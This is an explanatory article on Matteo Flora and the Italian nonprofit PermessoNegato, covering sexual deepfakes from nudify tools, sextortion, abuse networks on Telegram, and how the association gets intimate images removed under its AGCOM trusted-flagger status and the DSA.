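# Matteo Flora and PermessoNegato on sexual deepfakes and AI "nudify" tools

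## Who are Matteo Flora and PermessoNegato, and what problem do they work on?

Matteo Flora is an Italian entrepreneur, university lecturer and broadcaster. He is also president of PermessoNegato ("permission denied"), a nonprofit in Milan that helps people whose intimate pictures or videos are circulating without their consent. The association began work in 2019, before software that fakes nude photographs was widely used, and it now deals with faked images as well.

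Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual or nude images of a person, real or fabricated, that someone shares without that person's consent. A real image may have been sent to a partner, recorded secretly or stolen from a phone. Agreeing to be photographed, or sending a picture to one person, does not mean agreeing to let others see it.

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that somebody has made or altered with AI. Many come from nudify tools, which are apps, websites or chat bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. These tools generate an invented body, not the person's real one, and fit it to the photo so that the result looks like that person undressed. An ordinary portrait is enough, so someone who has never taken an intimate picture can still be a victim.

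Sextortion is a threat to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. *Sextortion, online sexual extortion is on the rise*, Martelli's article for the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, quotes Flora on how it usually works. The criminal needs only a chat and a few pre-recorded images. He can spend weeks sending greetings every morning and evening, and makes the demand only once the target feels attached. Flora calls the crime cheap to commit, low in risk because the offenders are often in distant countries, and profitable because people pay. He says AI matters more for the writing than for the pictures, because language models produce credible, correct Italian and let a gang run thousands of approaches at once, with a human taking over once the victim is trapped.

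One photograph can fall into all of these categories. If a pupil puts a classmate's picture through a nudify tool, the result is a sexual deepfake. Posting it in the class chat makes it NCII, and demanding money for not posting it is sextortion. Some researchers define NCII more broadly. In *Tackling Gender-Based Violence to Increase College Students' Well-Being*, Berlin, Coppola and colleagues also include creating such images without consent and threatening to spread them. By that definition, the pupil's deepfake is NCII even before anyone else sees it.

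### The association

PermessoNegato says it started in order to fill a gap. It told the newspaper Il Giorno that its service was free and fully anonymous, and that lawyers, psychologists and computer security experts contributed to it (interview excerpted by the news aggregator Zazoom in *La diffusione di immagini intime può spingere le vittime al suicidio*, 2026). The Italian news agency AGI (2020) described the association's early work as technological support for victims of online violence, hate attacks and "revenge porn".

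PermessoNegato is legally an *associazione di promozione sociale* (APS), a form of Italian nonprofit association, and is listed in the national APS register. In 2025, Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, made it a trusted flagger, which means platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. The decision, *Delibera n. 299/25/CONS*, describes the association's aim as technological support and legal guidance for victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and online violence.

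In practice, technological support means finding where the images are, identifying them and reporting them to the platform. The association told AGCOM that its staff train in digital forensics and open-source searching, with periodic drills in finding and capturing illegal content. It brings in outside professionals when needed. Its cases include real intimate images, sextortion and sexual deepfakes, and AGCOM recognised its competence in all three.

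Flora told Martelli that the association also offers "psychological first aid", with professional psychologists available very quickly. This matters because removing a picture does not by itself help someone who is panicking, and blackmailers rely on panic.

Part of PermessoNegato's work is preventive. *Protecting the Weaks*, its programme for a school in Lecco, gives teachers two hours and pupils four, and requires the teachers' session to come first. That session covers gender stereotypes, the dynamics of online harassment and how to support a pupil who has become a target. The order makes sense because a pupil who comes forward after the lesson should find an adult who knows what to do. Flora made a similar argument to Martelli about campaigns against sextortion. He argued that a campaign should reach the friends and relatives the target may turn to, because the target is paralysed at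 that moment and there is little point in addressing them.

The association also monitors Telegram. It counted 29 Italian groups for non-consensual and child sexual material there in 2020, and other investigators still found organised abuse networks in Italy and Spain, according to Desmarais (2026) in *Telegram hosts vast organised abuse networks in Spain and Italy, report finds*.

PermessoNegato calls itself a European point of reference in Milano Marathon's *PermessoNegato*, a page for runners who raise money for the association. It also says there that sexuality should be free as well as protected, and that nobody should feel guilty for what they have suffered. The association objects to what others do with people's intimate pictures, and does not tell people to stop taking them.

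### Flora's other roles

Outside the association, Flora hosts "Ciao, Internet!", a YouTube programme on technology policy, and "Intelligenze Artificiali" on the news channel TgCom24. *Matteo Giovanni Paolo Flora*, his speaker profile for the Trieste Next festival, lists him as adjunct professor of corporate reputation at the University of Pavia, with other teaching posts in generative AI and in AI safety.

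Flora founded The Fool, which the profile describes as a company in "narrative governance". An older biography from the Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights group of which he was a founding member, describes The Fool more concretely as a developer of software for online reputation, moderation and intellectual property protection. The same biography says he has worked as a computer forensics expert and an expert witness. He also co-founded 42 Law Firm, where he is a partner.

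His businesses therefore offer reputation and legal services, and a person whose intimate pictures are spreading might well need both. PermessoNegato's own help is free to the victim, but its work overlaps with his businesses, and AGCOM's decision does not settle whether that is a problem. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on platforms' duties, requires a trusted flagger to be independent of online platforms, and AGCOM looked closely at donations from Meta and Google when it checked this. The association also filed a declaration of independence from private parties in general, but AGCOM's reasoning concerns the platforms, not the president's firms.

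Flora speaks as PermessoNegato's president in some interviews and as a commentator elsewhere, and the association also issues its own statements. His remarks on his programme therefore don't necessarily represent PermessoNegato's policy.

### The argument over "revenge porn"

Newspapers and most of their readers call the subject "revenge porn". Flora and Edel Margherita Beckman (2021) use the term "non-consensual pornography", which they present as the one in scientific use. They wrote up the association's first casework, drawing on more than 18 months of work with victims, in *Non-consensual pornography and victim blaming. The role and responsibility of society*, published in the psychology journal *Psicobiettivo*. They define non-consensual pornography as unlawfully sharing explicit sexual pictures or videos that were "intended to remain private", without the consent of the person shown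 and with the aim of harming that person.

One objection to the term "revenge porn" is that it is often inaccurate. Some offenders do want revenge. IPSICO, an Italian psychotherapy institute, describes people who publish an ex-partner's pictures with a name, address or telephone number to punish infidelity (real or imagined) or the end of a relationship. But a blackmailer on another continent is not taking revenge on an ex-partner, and neither is a stranger who collects pictures in a Telegram group or a boy who tries a nudify tool on a classmate for a laugh.

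The word "revenge" is inaccurate and, worse, suggests that the victim wronged the offender first. IPSICO, drawing on research by Hall and Hearn, notes that the offender's reasons can present the act as a legitimate form of interpersonal vengeance. A newspaper that writes "revenge porn" unintentionally adopts the offender's version of events. "Non-consensual" instead describes what the offender did, which was to act without the victim's permission.

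The choice between the two names also matters to lawyers. Caletti's (2021) criminal law article, *Libertà e riservatezza sessuale all'epoca di internet*, devotes a section to what each name implies for criminal policy. Caletti then discusses what the lack of consent means for the offender's state of mind, borrowing from the "affirmative consent" theories that several US states apply to sex crimes, under which consent must be given and cannot be presumed from silence. If the offence is defined mainly by the lack of consent, showing that he bore no grudge does little to help a defendant. Flora and Beckman cite two earlier articles by Caletti, so the association's vocabulary comes partly from this legal debate.

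One good argument for the old name, "revenge porn", is that people recognise it. Someone who finds their pictures online will probably search for the phrase they know. Britain's national service is still called the Revenge Porn Helpline. PermessoNegato objects to the phrase but has never ruled it out completely, and lists it among the topics of its school programme.

The term it preferred in 2021 also has problems. "Pornography" describes a private picture from the viewer's side, as if the person in it had performed for an audience. The definition also fits sexual deepfakes badly. A fabricated nude was never "intended to remain private" by the person it appears to show, because that person never made it or knew of it. Read strictly, the requirement of an intent to harm would also exclude people who share images for money or amusement, which is part of the problem with "revenge" too. The broader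 term NCII avoids these problems. The article already listed it as a keyword, and in recent texts the association refers to the non-consensual sharing of intimate images or material.

### Blame, shame and psychological harm

Victim blaming means holding the person in the picture responsible for what somebody else did with it, for example by saying that she should not have taken the photo or that he should not have trusted a stranger. Flora and Beckman name victim blaming in their title and treat it as a responsibility of society as a whole. They also describe the kinds of help people asked for, the psychological consequences for them, and how harm that begins online carries over into the rest of the victim's life.

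Discussing victims' mental health, Corradi and Bozzato (2025) similarly argue in *Condivisione non consensuale di materiali intimi* that a culture of gender stereotypes trivialises the violence by blaming victims and misrepresenting the facts, while the victims' whole reputation is ruined. They suggest that the right to be forgotten, usually discussed for people who have served a sentence, also belongs to victims.

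Blame makes victims ashamed, and ashamed people keep quiet. PermessoNegato told Il Giorno that these are "crimes of shame" and that many victims prefer not to ask for help. Flora used almost the same expression with Martelli and said that those affected fear being judged naive. Their silence delays a response, and Flora considers the first hours decisive, according to Zazoom's *Deepfake e immagini intime diffuse senza consenso* (2026), which relays an Orizzonte Scuola article on his advice. Blackmail also depends on shame, because a victim who could tell a friend without embarrassment would have much less reason to pay.

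The same November 2026 article treats stolen photos and photos manipulated with AI as one problem. There is a good case for doing so. People who receive a sexual deepfake may believe it is real and blame the victim for taking or sending an intimate picture, though the victim did neither. Even those who know it is fake have still seen a convincing nude with the victim's face. The victim must then choose between letting it pass and explaining to colleagues or classmates that the body is not theirs.

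Flora's description of the harm is consistent with the clinical literature. The review *Psychological aspects of Revenge Porn phenomena* reports anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among victims. Speaking to Martelli about sextortion, Flora compared its effects to a post-traumatic disorder, with constant hypervigilance, lasting distrust and isolation, and called the guilt and helplessness "devastating". Citing an Australian study, not the association's own files, he said that 51% of those affected think of suicide as their first reaction. That figure concerns sextortion and can't be assumed to hold for every victim of NCII or a nudify tool.

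### How many people ask for help

PermessoNegato told Il Giorno that more than 6,000 people had turned to it by September 2026, an average of somewhat under a thousand a year since 2019. This figure counts requests for help, so it doesn't measure how common the abuse is in Italy, and the association's remark about shame implies that the count misses many victims.

The most detailed public breakdown concerns sextortion. Martelli, using PermessoNegato's data, reports that cases quadrupled in four years, from "a few dozen" in 2020 to almost 400 in 2024. A fourfold rise to 400 implies about 100 cases in 2020, which is more than "a few dozen", but both descriptions show a clear increase. At least 133 people paid a total of more than €45,000, against demands of more than €390,000. The average was roughly €340 for each person who paid, which suggests that the blackmailers rely on many small payments.

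Men made up 91% of these sextortion victims, often adults with stable incomes. This can be consistent with Flora and Beckman's paper, which lists "gender-based offence" among its keywords, because people who commit sextortion for money look for victims who can pay, and those victims need not resemble people whose ex-partners publish pictures to humiliate them. Flora told Martelli that there is no single profile. Given the 91% figure, the sextortion files can't be treated as representative of everyone the association helps.

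SWGfL, the British charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, recorded nearly 25,000 reports in 2025, 11% more than the year before and the most since the helpline opened in 2015. One person may make several reports, so this number is not directly comparable with PermessoNegato's 6,000 people. Even allowing generously for this, the Italian association appears to work on a much smaller scale, although Italy's population is not far below Britain's.

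PermessoNegato has given no public figure for the share of requests that concern sexual deepfakes or nudify tools, although AGCOM's decision confirms that it handles such material. By contrast, Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, which covers the British helpline, has a section on synthetic sexual images. In late 2025 PermessoNegato told AGCOM that it was still building an internal dashboard to track NCII and sextortion and gather anonymous data for its yearly report. The dashboard will not show how many cases involve AI unless the association also separates fabricated images from real ones.

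## What did PermessoNegato find on Telegram, and what did nudify bots add?

Telegram is a messaging app that also works as a broadcasting service. *Characterizing Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse on Telegram Groups and Channels* (Franco, Gaggi and Palazzi, 2024) describes its basic parts as groups, channels and bots. A group is a shared chat with up to 200,000 members. A channel carries messages one way, from its administrator to any number of subscribers. A bot is an automated account that performs a task when somebody messages it. Anyone can find a public group or channel by searching, but a private one requires an invitation.

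### The count of May 2020

In May 2020 PermessoNegato announced that it had found 29 Italian groups with more than 2 million users between them. It reported them to Telegram, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores distribute Telegram. According to AGI, the association had already flagged the same groups on 8 February, and Telegram had taken no action.

PermessoNegato said the failure showed that Telegram intended to be "an active part" of the distribution of child sexual material, and perhaps to profit from it. Three months of inaction is good evidence of neglect but much weaker evidence of intention, because a company that ignores its inbox behaves the same way as one that wants the groups to stay.

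When the announcement came, newspapers had been investigating the groups, and hackers linked to Anonymous had published the names and telephone numbers of people in the chats. On 30 April the police said they had identified the administrators of three channels, including a 17-year-old who had made about €5,000 selling images. But the channels stayed up, and Flora told AGI that the ones the press kept mentioning were "perfectly functioning".

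He also asked journalists not to print even part of the groups' names, because any clue helps people who want to join. But the police had given all three names in full in *Postale*, Polizia di Stato's announcement of the operation.

### How many people are 2 million users?

PermessoNegato reached the figure of 2 million by adding up the members of each group, so it counted a user who had joined five groups five times. Flora acknowledged to AGI that many of the users would certainly belong to more than one group.

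The 2 million memberships across 29 groups could represent anywhere from about 69,000 to 2 million separate accounts. There would be 2 million if nobody had joined more than one group, 500,000 if each person had joined four, and about 69,000, the average group size, if the same people had joined all 29. The association published no measure of overlap that would narrow this range.

Membership also doesn't show what a person did. Some members post pictures, many only look, and a few may be journalists, police officers or victims searching for their own images.

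Flora added that the number of users had recently risen sharply. Because this was a combined total, the rise could reflect new people arriving, perhaps drawn by the publicity he was worried about, or existing members joining more groups, for instance as a precaution against closures.

The average of 69,000 is surprisingly high. Franco and colleagues, relying on earlier research into Italian groups, say that groups usually have between a few dozen and 30,000 members, with peaks of 60,000 in those for material filmed with hidden cameras. PermessoNegato may have picked out the largest groups, or included channels, which have no size limit. Nobody can check this without the list of groups, and Flora's own advice on names is a good reason not to publish it.

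PermessoNegato's *State of Revenge* report of November 2020 found 89 Telegram groups and channels with about 6 million users, again counting people once for every group they had joined. Both totals had roughly tripled in six months, but the average group size stayed almost the same, at about 67,000 users, so the increase came from counting more groups rather than from larger ones. The list may have grown because new groups opened, because PermessoNegato got better at finding them, or both.

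*Condivisione non consensuale di materiale intimo* (Garbo, 2023), a degree thesis at the University of Padua, cites PermessoNegato's 2022 estimate that Italy had about 2 million victims of NCII, or 4% of the population, and that almost 9% of Italians knew one. The association's press release estimated that 14 million people had looked at such images. These estimates cover the whole country and are unrelated to Telegram memberships, so this figure of 2 million and the earlier one do not show a trend.

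### The nudify bot of 2020

PermessoNegato's counts covered groups where people shared images. In October 2020, between the two counts, a study by Sensity, a company that tracks manipulated media, showed that Telegram also hosted a service for fabricating images.

Nudify tools existed before the Telegram bot. In 2019 the makers of one app withdrew it soon after a critical article caused an outcry. The Telegram bot was harder to shut down through public pressure, and it was easier to use because it was free and ran on an ordinary phone. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* stresses this accessibility and warns that users could take the images elsewhere for public shaming or extortion.

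Sensity's analysts examined the bot and seven connected channels. MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020) reports their main results. The bot started in July 2019, and within a year its users had targeted at least 100,000 women. Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive and a co-author of the study, said some of those pictured were visibly under age. In a poll of 7,200 users, about 70% came from Russia or other Russian-speaking countries. Most targets were private individuals whom the users said they knew in real life or had found on Instagram.

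The seven channels had over 100,000 members in total, which again counts some people more than once. Sensity also knew that the main group had more than 45,000 unique members, so the number of distinct accounts was between that and the total. PermessoNegato's figure has no comparable lower bound.

The operators already charged about $1.50 for extras such as faster processing. To keep people involved, they let users post their results for others to judge, and those who collected enough approval earned credit towards the paid features. Patrini compared it to a game. The women in the pictures probably did not know the images existed. Sensity tried to contact the few it could identify, and none replied.

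Telegram did not answer Sensity or the magazine. Some of the victims lived in Italy, and Sensity updated its summary to report that the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had opened an investigation into Telegram and would consider measures to limit the spread of such software. Any result of that investigation is hard to trace, although the Garante blocked a nudify app in 2025.

There appears to be no public statement by Flora or PermessoNegato, from 2020 or later, about Telegram's nudify bots, even though the association had just accused the platform of complicity. The closest is Flora's advice of November 2026, relayed by Zazoom, for people whose images are already spreading. That advice doesn't warn about the tools, so it isn't evidence that he made a prediction about bots.

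### What AI Forensics found in 2026

In 2020, Flora and the association claimed that the groups survived reports and police action, that publicity helped them recruit, and that Telegram might be profiting. The best later evidence on these claims is *Harassment As Infrastructure*, which the European nonprofit AI Forensics published in April 2026.

Its researchers searched Telegram, Google and Reddit for terms and group names they knew from earlier cases, then followed invitation links from one group to the next. They found 16 groups and channels this way, eight Italian and eight Spanish. They collected messages from 22 December 2025 to 10 February 2026, which they describe as six weeks but is slightly over seven. They also examined 19 bots by hand. They replaced each user's identifier with a code so they could recognise the same account in several groups without keeping its identity.

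The collection contained almost 2.8 million messages. Only 19,102 came from the Spanish groups, so by message count the study is overwhelmingly about Italy. AI Forensics counted 24,671 active users, meaning accounts that had posted at least once.

That number has been misrepresented. An open letter that AI Forensics published two weeks later refers to more than 25,000 "active daily users", but a user needed to post only one message in the whole period to be counted. Desmarais reported that the content reached about 52,000 people, adding 27,000 for Italy to 25,000 for Spain. In the study, those are the approximate sizes of the largest single group in each country, so their sum does not measure how many people the content reached. AI Forensics itself describes all 24,671 as users "perpetrating violence", which is too strong because it also observed women in the chats advertising their own erotic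 services and men looking for dates.

Still, the AI Forensics study includes data on the overlap between groups, which PermessoNegato's count did not. The active senders listed for each group add up to about 39,000, while the whole network had 24,671, so the average sender posted in roughly 1.6 of the 16 groups. At that rate, 2 million memberships would belong to about 1.3 million accounts. This is only an illustration, because people who posted in 2026 are a poor guide to everyone who had joined a group in 2020, and a search across 29 groups would probably find more overlap than one across 16.

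The eight Italian groups and channels had about 86,000 memberships in total, an average of under 11,000 each. AI Forensics did not try to find every group and says that its sample is not representative, so these figures are not evidence of a collapse since 2020.

Membership counts may also be a weaker measure of the abuse than they used to be. In the larger Italian groups, people posted constantly but shared relatively little in the open, and the word "private" appeared 21,045 times, often in invitations to continue elsewhere. AI Forensics suggests that big groups have become places to recruit and make contact, while most of the images are exchanged in private chats. It cautiously links this shift to recent scandals and police operations. If so, pressure on the groups changed how they operate, but it also made the abuse harder to observe.

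Flora's complaint about the groups' persistence is well supported. Telegram closed several of the groups during the study, but they reopened under the same names within hours. According to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram*, AI Forensics told the news agency AFP that all of them were active when it wrote up its findings. Franco and colleagues report that administrators keep backup copies of their groups so that the groups can survive a ban.

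His advice about names looks sensible too. Italian users were still asking for a notorious forum by name months after it had closed, and asking where to find something similar. AI Forensics withheld the names of all the groups, channels and bots it studied.

### What the bots changed

AI Forensics found that members sought and advertised nudify bots more often than any other service. Since these tools need only an ordinary portrait, members treated social media as a source of photos, mentioning TikTok 19,625 times and Instagram 2,181 times. Some members also wanted fake audio in the victim's voice.

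By 2026, some users were also promoting the bots for commission. One advertisement offered affiliates 40% of the takings for bringing in customers and promised $30 to $60 a day at the start. Whether anyone earned that much is unknown. In the earlier Sensity case, users promoted the bot by showing off their results to each other.

Bots also handle routine tasks, such as issuing invitations, announcing a group's rules and expelling spammers. Automating much of the administrator's work helps explain how a group can come back so quickly after a closure.

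AI Forensics reports both real and fake images but gives no percentage for either, because it never downloaded the pictures, for ethical reasons, and so could not sort them. The word "bot" appeared in 16,232 messages, but it covered tools for hacking and for finding people's addresses as well as nudify tools. "Deepfake" appeared in only 170, and the Italian and Spanish verbs for undressing in 777. Members may well use slang that a keyword search misses. Even so, these counts are small beside the 101,153 messages with a word for "girlfriend" or the 106,013 that mentioned an "ex", though not all of those messages necessarily involved an image.

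The largest trade it describes is in archives, which are big collections of images and videos that members swap or sell. Lifetime access typically cost €20 to €50, and monthly access started at €5. Some sellers advertised child sexual abuse material. The bots seem to have added a new source of images to an existing market, with no sign that they have replaced the old sources.

Buyers paid through PayPal, Apple Pay, cryptocurrency and Bizum, a Spanish bank transfer service. PayPal and Bizum payments may leave a record that investigators can follow. This could help PermessoNegato, which has a voluntary reporting arrangement with PayPal, according to AGCOM's December 2025 decision. The decision names five other partners, not including Telegram.

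PermessoNegato's suspicion in 2020 that Telegram had a profit motive remains plausible but unproven. AI Forensics is more careful on this point. It argues that large, busy groups bring Telegram advertising and subscriptions, which gives the company little reason to moderate aggressively. It puts Telegram's 2024 income from Premium subscriptions at $292 million, but has no estimate of how much of that comes from abusive groups. It also says explicitly that the design features that help abusers do not prove that Telegram intends the abuse.

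### Telegram's replies

Telegram had ignored Sensity in 2020. This time it answered. It told AFP that its terms strictly forbid sharing non-consensual intimate images, including pornographic deepfakes, and that its moderation prevents mass distribution better than that of the very large platforms under the strictest EU rules. (Telegram says it has too few EU users to fall into that category.)

In its longer statement to Desmarais, Telegram argued that the groups have to recruit on other platforms because they cannot spread on Telegram alone, where no algorithm promotes content and the company moderates search. AI Forensics did find invitation links on Reddit, but it also found groups by searching inside Telegram, as well as channels with over 20,000 subscribers that shared lists of links to other groups. Telegram added that Premium is optional and offers nothing specific to abusers, and that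 it does not profit from content it actively takes down. The claim about profit does not cover content Telegram has not taken down, which is what the dispute is about.

Telegram also said that it had blocked nearly 12 million groups and channels in 2026, more than 153,000 of them linked to child abuse material, as quoted in Madhyamam's *Thousands of men use Telegram groups to spy on women*. The counter on Telegram's safety page has since passed 16.8 million. These totals cover every kind of violation. Telegram does not say how many of the blocked groups returned, and a group that it closed three times could add three to the counter and still be open.

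Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, accused the EU of using NGOs and the media to justify surveillance and censorship, according to AI Forensics' open letter of 23 April, *Networks of abuse, no accountability* (2026).

### The open letter

The letter asks the European Commission to make Telegram ban nudify bots and to designate it a very large online platform, which would require it to assess and reduce the risk of gender-based violence. It also asks member states to coordinate their enforcement and to write the EU directive on violence against women into national law. The signatories want truly private messages left alone, and call for clear criteria for nominally private chats with thousands of members.

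A ban on Telegram bots would address only part of the problem, since AI Forensics also saw members exchanging advice on getting sexualised images out of general chatbots. It would still matter, because a bot inside the group introduces the tool to people who might never have looked for one.

AI Forensics announced the letter as the work of "80+ NGOs and experts", which is accurate, but further down the same page attributed it to more than 80 organisations. The list has 53 organisations and 36 individuals, including AI Forensics itself and the study's lead researcher, Silvia Semenzin. Fifteen of the organisations are Italian, mostly women's groups and anti-violence centres.

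Neither PermessoNegato nor Flora is on the list, and neither appears to have explained why. They may have disagreed with the demands, or they may not have been asked. The association's language about Telegram in 2020 was, if anything, harsher than the letter's.

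## How does PermessoNegato get images removed, and how well does it work?

When a victim asks for help, PermessoNegato finds the images, documents them and asks the company hosting them to take them down. If all goes well, the process ends with the platform blocking further copies. PermessoNegato cannot delete anything itself, so its results depend a great deal on which company hosts the images.

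### From the request to the platform's decision

When a victim contacts the association, it opens a file in a ticketing system, software that help desks use to track requests. It told AGCOM that its technical and legal team works in a separate digital environment, which should limit how many people see the material.

Victims need to save the evidence before the image is removed. Once a platform deletes a post, the account name, date and web address may disappear with it, and the victim may need them for the police. Regione Piemonte, the regional government of Piedmont, advises victims to break off all contact but not to delete things. This is hard advice to follow, because a frightened person may want to wipe the whole conversation. If the person in the picture is a minor, saving or forwarding the image can be a crime, so a teacher should note where it is and leave the copying to the police.

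The association then reports the image to the platform. A useful report gives the image's exact web address and explains why the content is illegal. The explanation is the difficult part, because an intimate picture of an adult doesn't show whether that person agreed to its publication. A moderator may not realise that a convincing sexual deepfake is fake. An organisation that has already spoken to the victim can tell the moderator that the image is fake or was published without consent.

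The platform may remove the image, restrict access to it or leave it up. A victim whose report fails can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body, but the platform does not have to follow that body's ruling. *Instagram took down your post or restricted your account*, a guide from ADR Center, the first such body that AGCOM certified, says the DSA does not only protect people who have lost their own posts.

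### Why the first hours matter

Flora advised in November 2026 that the first hours are decisive when somebody spreads an intimate image without consent, as Zazoom relays. He was speaking at the Stati Generali della Scuola Digitale, a national conference on schools and technology in Varese. His session covered what pupils, families, teachers and head teachers can do immediately, and was moderated by Francesco Sacco, who teaches digital economy at SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan. The three-day programme had more than 80 speakers and an evening open to families, according to Bassani (2026), in *Stati Generali della Scuola Digitale, Varese al centro del dibattito nazionale*.

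The way images spread supports him. Suppose a pupil posts a fake nude in a chat with 25 members. At that point there is one post to remove and 25 people to talk to. If five of them forward it to other chats of the same size, there are six posts and up to 150 people, some of whom may already have saved the picture. Any later report covers only the copies somebody has found.

Courts are even slower. According to a bill in the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, victims can already seek urgent injunctions and damages, but these remedies are limited given how fast digital content spreads.

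Speed is also a good reason to address schools. A class chat is private, so the platform may have little to act on until a member reports the post. Teachers and parents don't need anyone's permission to talk to the pupils the same morning and get them to stop forwarding the picture.

### How platforms recognise copies

Removing a post doesn't stop someone from uploading the same picture again. Platforms use image hashes, which are short codes computed from an image, to recognize further copies.

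Imagine a simple system that shrinks every picture to a grid of four by four grey squares. It writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a code of 16 digits. The platform treats two codes as a match if they differ in no more than two places. A victim has reported one fake nude, and two more pictures then arrive:

| Picture | Code | Digits that differ from the reported fake |
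|---|---|---|
| The reported fake | 1100 1110 0110 0011 | – |
| A smaller copy of it | 1100 1110 0110 0111 | 1 |
| A new fake made from the same portrait | 1100 0101 1001 1010 | 9 |

The platform catches the smaller copy because resizing barely changes the pattern of light and dark. It misses the new fake because the tool has generated a different body, even though the face at the top is the same and the first four digits match. Real systems use longer codes and better methods, but they have the same weakness.

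Hashing therefore works well for stopping one picture from circulating, but it does little to stop somebody from making more. A nudify tool can produce many fakes from one portrait, and each needs its own hash. Hashing the portrait would not help much, because the platform would then mainly detect the innocent photo.

Victims can also create hashes themselves. *Awareness · Rights · Resources*, an online guide to help services, describes StopNCII, for adults, and Take It Down, for anyone who was under 18 when the image was made. Both compute the hash on the person's own device, so the picture never leaves it, and participating platforms block uploads that match. Meta, TikTok and Pornhub take part in both. This can help with sextortion in particular, because a victim who still has the picture can submit its hash before the blackmailer publishes anything, which weakens the threat, though only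 on participating platforms.

PermessoNegato told AGCOM that it uses hashing and reporting software from Meta and from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs Take It Down.

### AGCOM's decision

PermessoNegato applied for trusted flagger status on 15 September 2025. AGCOM asked twice for more information, including people's roles, their training and the technology they used to find content. It held a hearing on 10 November and granted the status for three years on 3 December.

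The status expressly extends to sexual deepfakes, so a platform cannot argue that the association's competence stops at real photographs.

AGCOM accepted ten of the 16 applications it received in 2025, according to its *Relazione annuale dell’Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni*, a yearly account of how it applies the DSA. The regulation encourages regulators to limit the number of flaggers, on the reasoning that priority loses its value if too many organisations have it. Besides PermessoNegato, the flaggers on AGCOM's register include Associazione Meter, a child protection group whose status covers non-consensual sharing when the victim is under 18.

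The association's main evidence of competence was its record in voluntary programmes, in which companies agree to take reports from outside organisations though no law requires it. It has such arrangements with Meta, Google, YouTube, TikTok and Aylo, which owns Pornhub, and also with PayPal, which handles payments and does not host pictures.

PermessoNegato said it had sent these programmes several hundred reports, with an average success rate of about 75%. Results were best at Meta, Aylo and TikTok, which remove content immediately and use hashes to prevent new uploads. Google and YouTube were slower and accepted fewer reports. The association attributed this to procedures that require outside verification or third-party involvement.

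### What the 75% leaves out

The 75% success rate is the association's own figure. AGCOM repeated it without defining success or describing any check of the underlying cases. Success could mean that the platform removed the reported post, or that the picture stopped circulating, which is much harder to achieve. There is also no figure for how long the removals took.

The decision does not specify whether the association averaged the platforms' removal rates or calculated the share of all reported images that were removed. If one platform removed 90% of 300 reported images and another removed 60% of 100, the first method would give 75% and the second 82.5%.

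"Several hundred" reports is also surprisingly few for an association that more than 6,000 people have asked for help. The number is low partly because many sextortion victims need advice before anything has appeared online. One report may also cover several images, and some reports probably go through a platform's ordinary form. The 75% describes only part of the association's work, so it is not the chance of success for any one person asking for help.

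The figure doesn't separate out sexual deepfakes. Removal could work better than average for them if platforms ban them outright, or worse if moderators mistake them for ordinary pornography. The average also covers only companies that had already agreed to cooperate, which excludes Telegram.

The French hotline Point de Contact, also a trusted flagger, classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal in 2025. Its removal rate was 97% overall but only 64% for NCII, according to *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), a notice from INHOPE, the international network of such hotlines. PermessoNegato may count removals differently, so its 75% rate does not show that it is more effective. The gap within Point de Contact's own results suggests that intimate images are harder to get removed than other illegal material, even for an organisation with official status. The problem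 of proving a lack of consent may be part of the reason.

Better figures should come from the annual report that every trusted flagger has to publish. The DSA requires it to break down the flagger's notices by company, type of content and what the company did. PermessoNegato's first report does not seem to be available as of early December 2026, but its first full year as a flagger ended only on 3 December. AGCOM's account of 2025 does not include results for individual flaggers.

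### The donations from Meta and Google

Donations are PermessoNegato's main source of income, and between 2022 and 2024 some came from Meta and Google, companies whose decisions it may need to challenge. The main risk is that it might hesitate to criticise Meta in public or send it fewer difficult cases. A refusal to report an image on Instagram is a smaller concern.

AGCOM examined the association's accounts for those three years and its forecast for 2025. It concluded that the companies had given the money without earmarking it or attaching conditions, and that the payments were not fees for a service or sponsorship. It found no direct ties between the platforms and the association or its members. It also relied on draft guidelines from the European Commission, which allow a trusted flagger to take platform money if this does not compromise its independence. Under the draft, regulators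 should consider the size and nature of the funding and, above all, its possible effect on the flagger's decisions.

However, AGCOM wrote that the share of the association's funds coming from platforms was large enough to need constant monitoring. On top of the annual report, PermessoNegato must send AGCOM an update every three months on the platforms' donations, its detection and reporting work on those platforms, and its safeguards for independence. It is sensible to require both donation and reporting data, because AGCOM could then see if PermessoNegato made fewer reports to a company that had just increased its donation. AGCOM can reopen the question of the association's status at any time.

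The public can't make the same check because AGCOM did not publish the percentage and the quarterly updates go to the regulator. Losing Meta and Google's funding would be a nuisance if they supply 10% of the budget, but it might force the service to close if they supply 60%.

Some evidence suggests that the association is independent of its donors. It told a regulator that Google, one of its donors, performed worse than Aylo and TikTok, which AGCOM does not name as donors. But its harshest public accusations were against Telegram, which AGCOM doesn't name as a donor either. Besides receiving donations, the association keeps its files in Google's cloud service for nonprofits and uses Meta's hashing software. AGCOM's reasoning on independence does not discuss either of these links.

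### What the DSA requires, and how far it reaches Telegram

Article 22 of the DSA requires online platforms to prioritise reports from trusted flaggers and decide on them without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in hours, and platforms can disagree with a report. A trusted flagger must have expertise, be independent of platforms, and report diligently, accurately and objectively.

Unlike the voluntary programmes, this duty applies to platforms that never signed an agreement with PermessoNegato. That could be a real change for Telegram, where the association's reports led to no action in 2020.

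The duty applies only where Telegram works as an online platform, meaning where it spreads content to the public. This includes open channels and public groups, but not private conversations between people the sender has chosen. Some groups are labelled private but let in anyone with a link. Under the DSA's recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, a group is treated as public if newcomers get in automatically, without a person deciding whom to admit. A group labelled private could therefore count as public if a bot lets everybody in. But AI Forensics found that much of the exchange of images had moved to truly private chats, where Article 22 gives PermessoNegato no priority.

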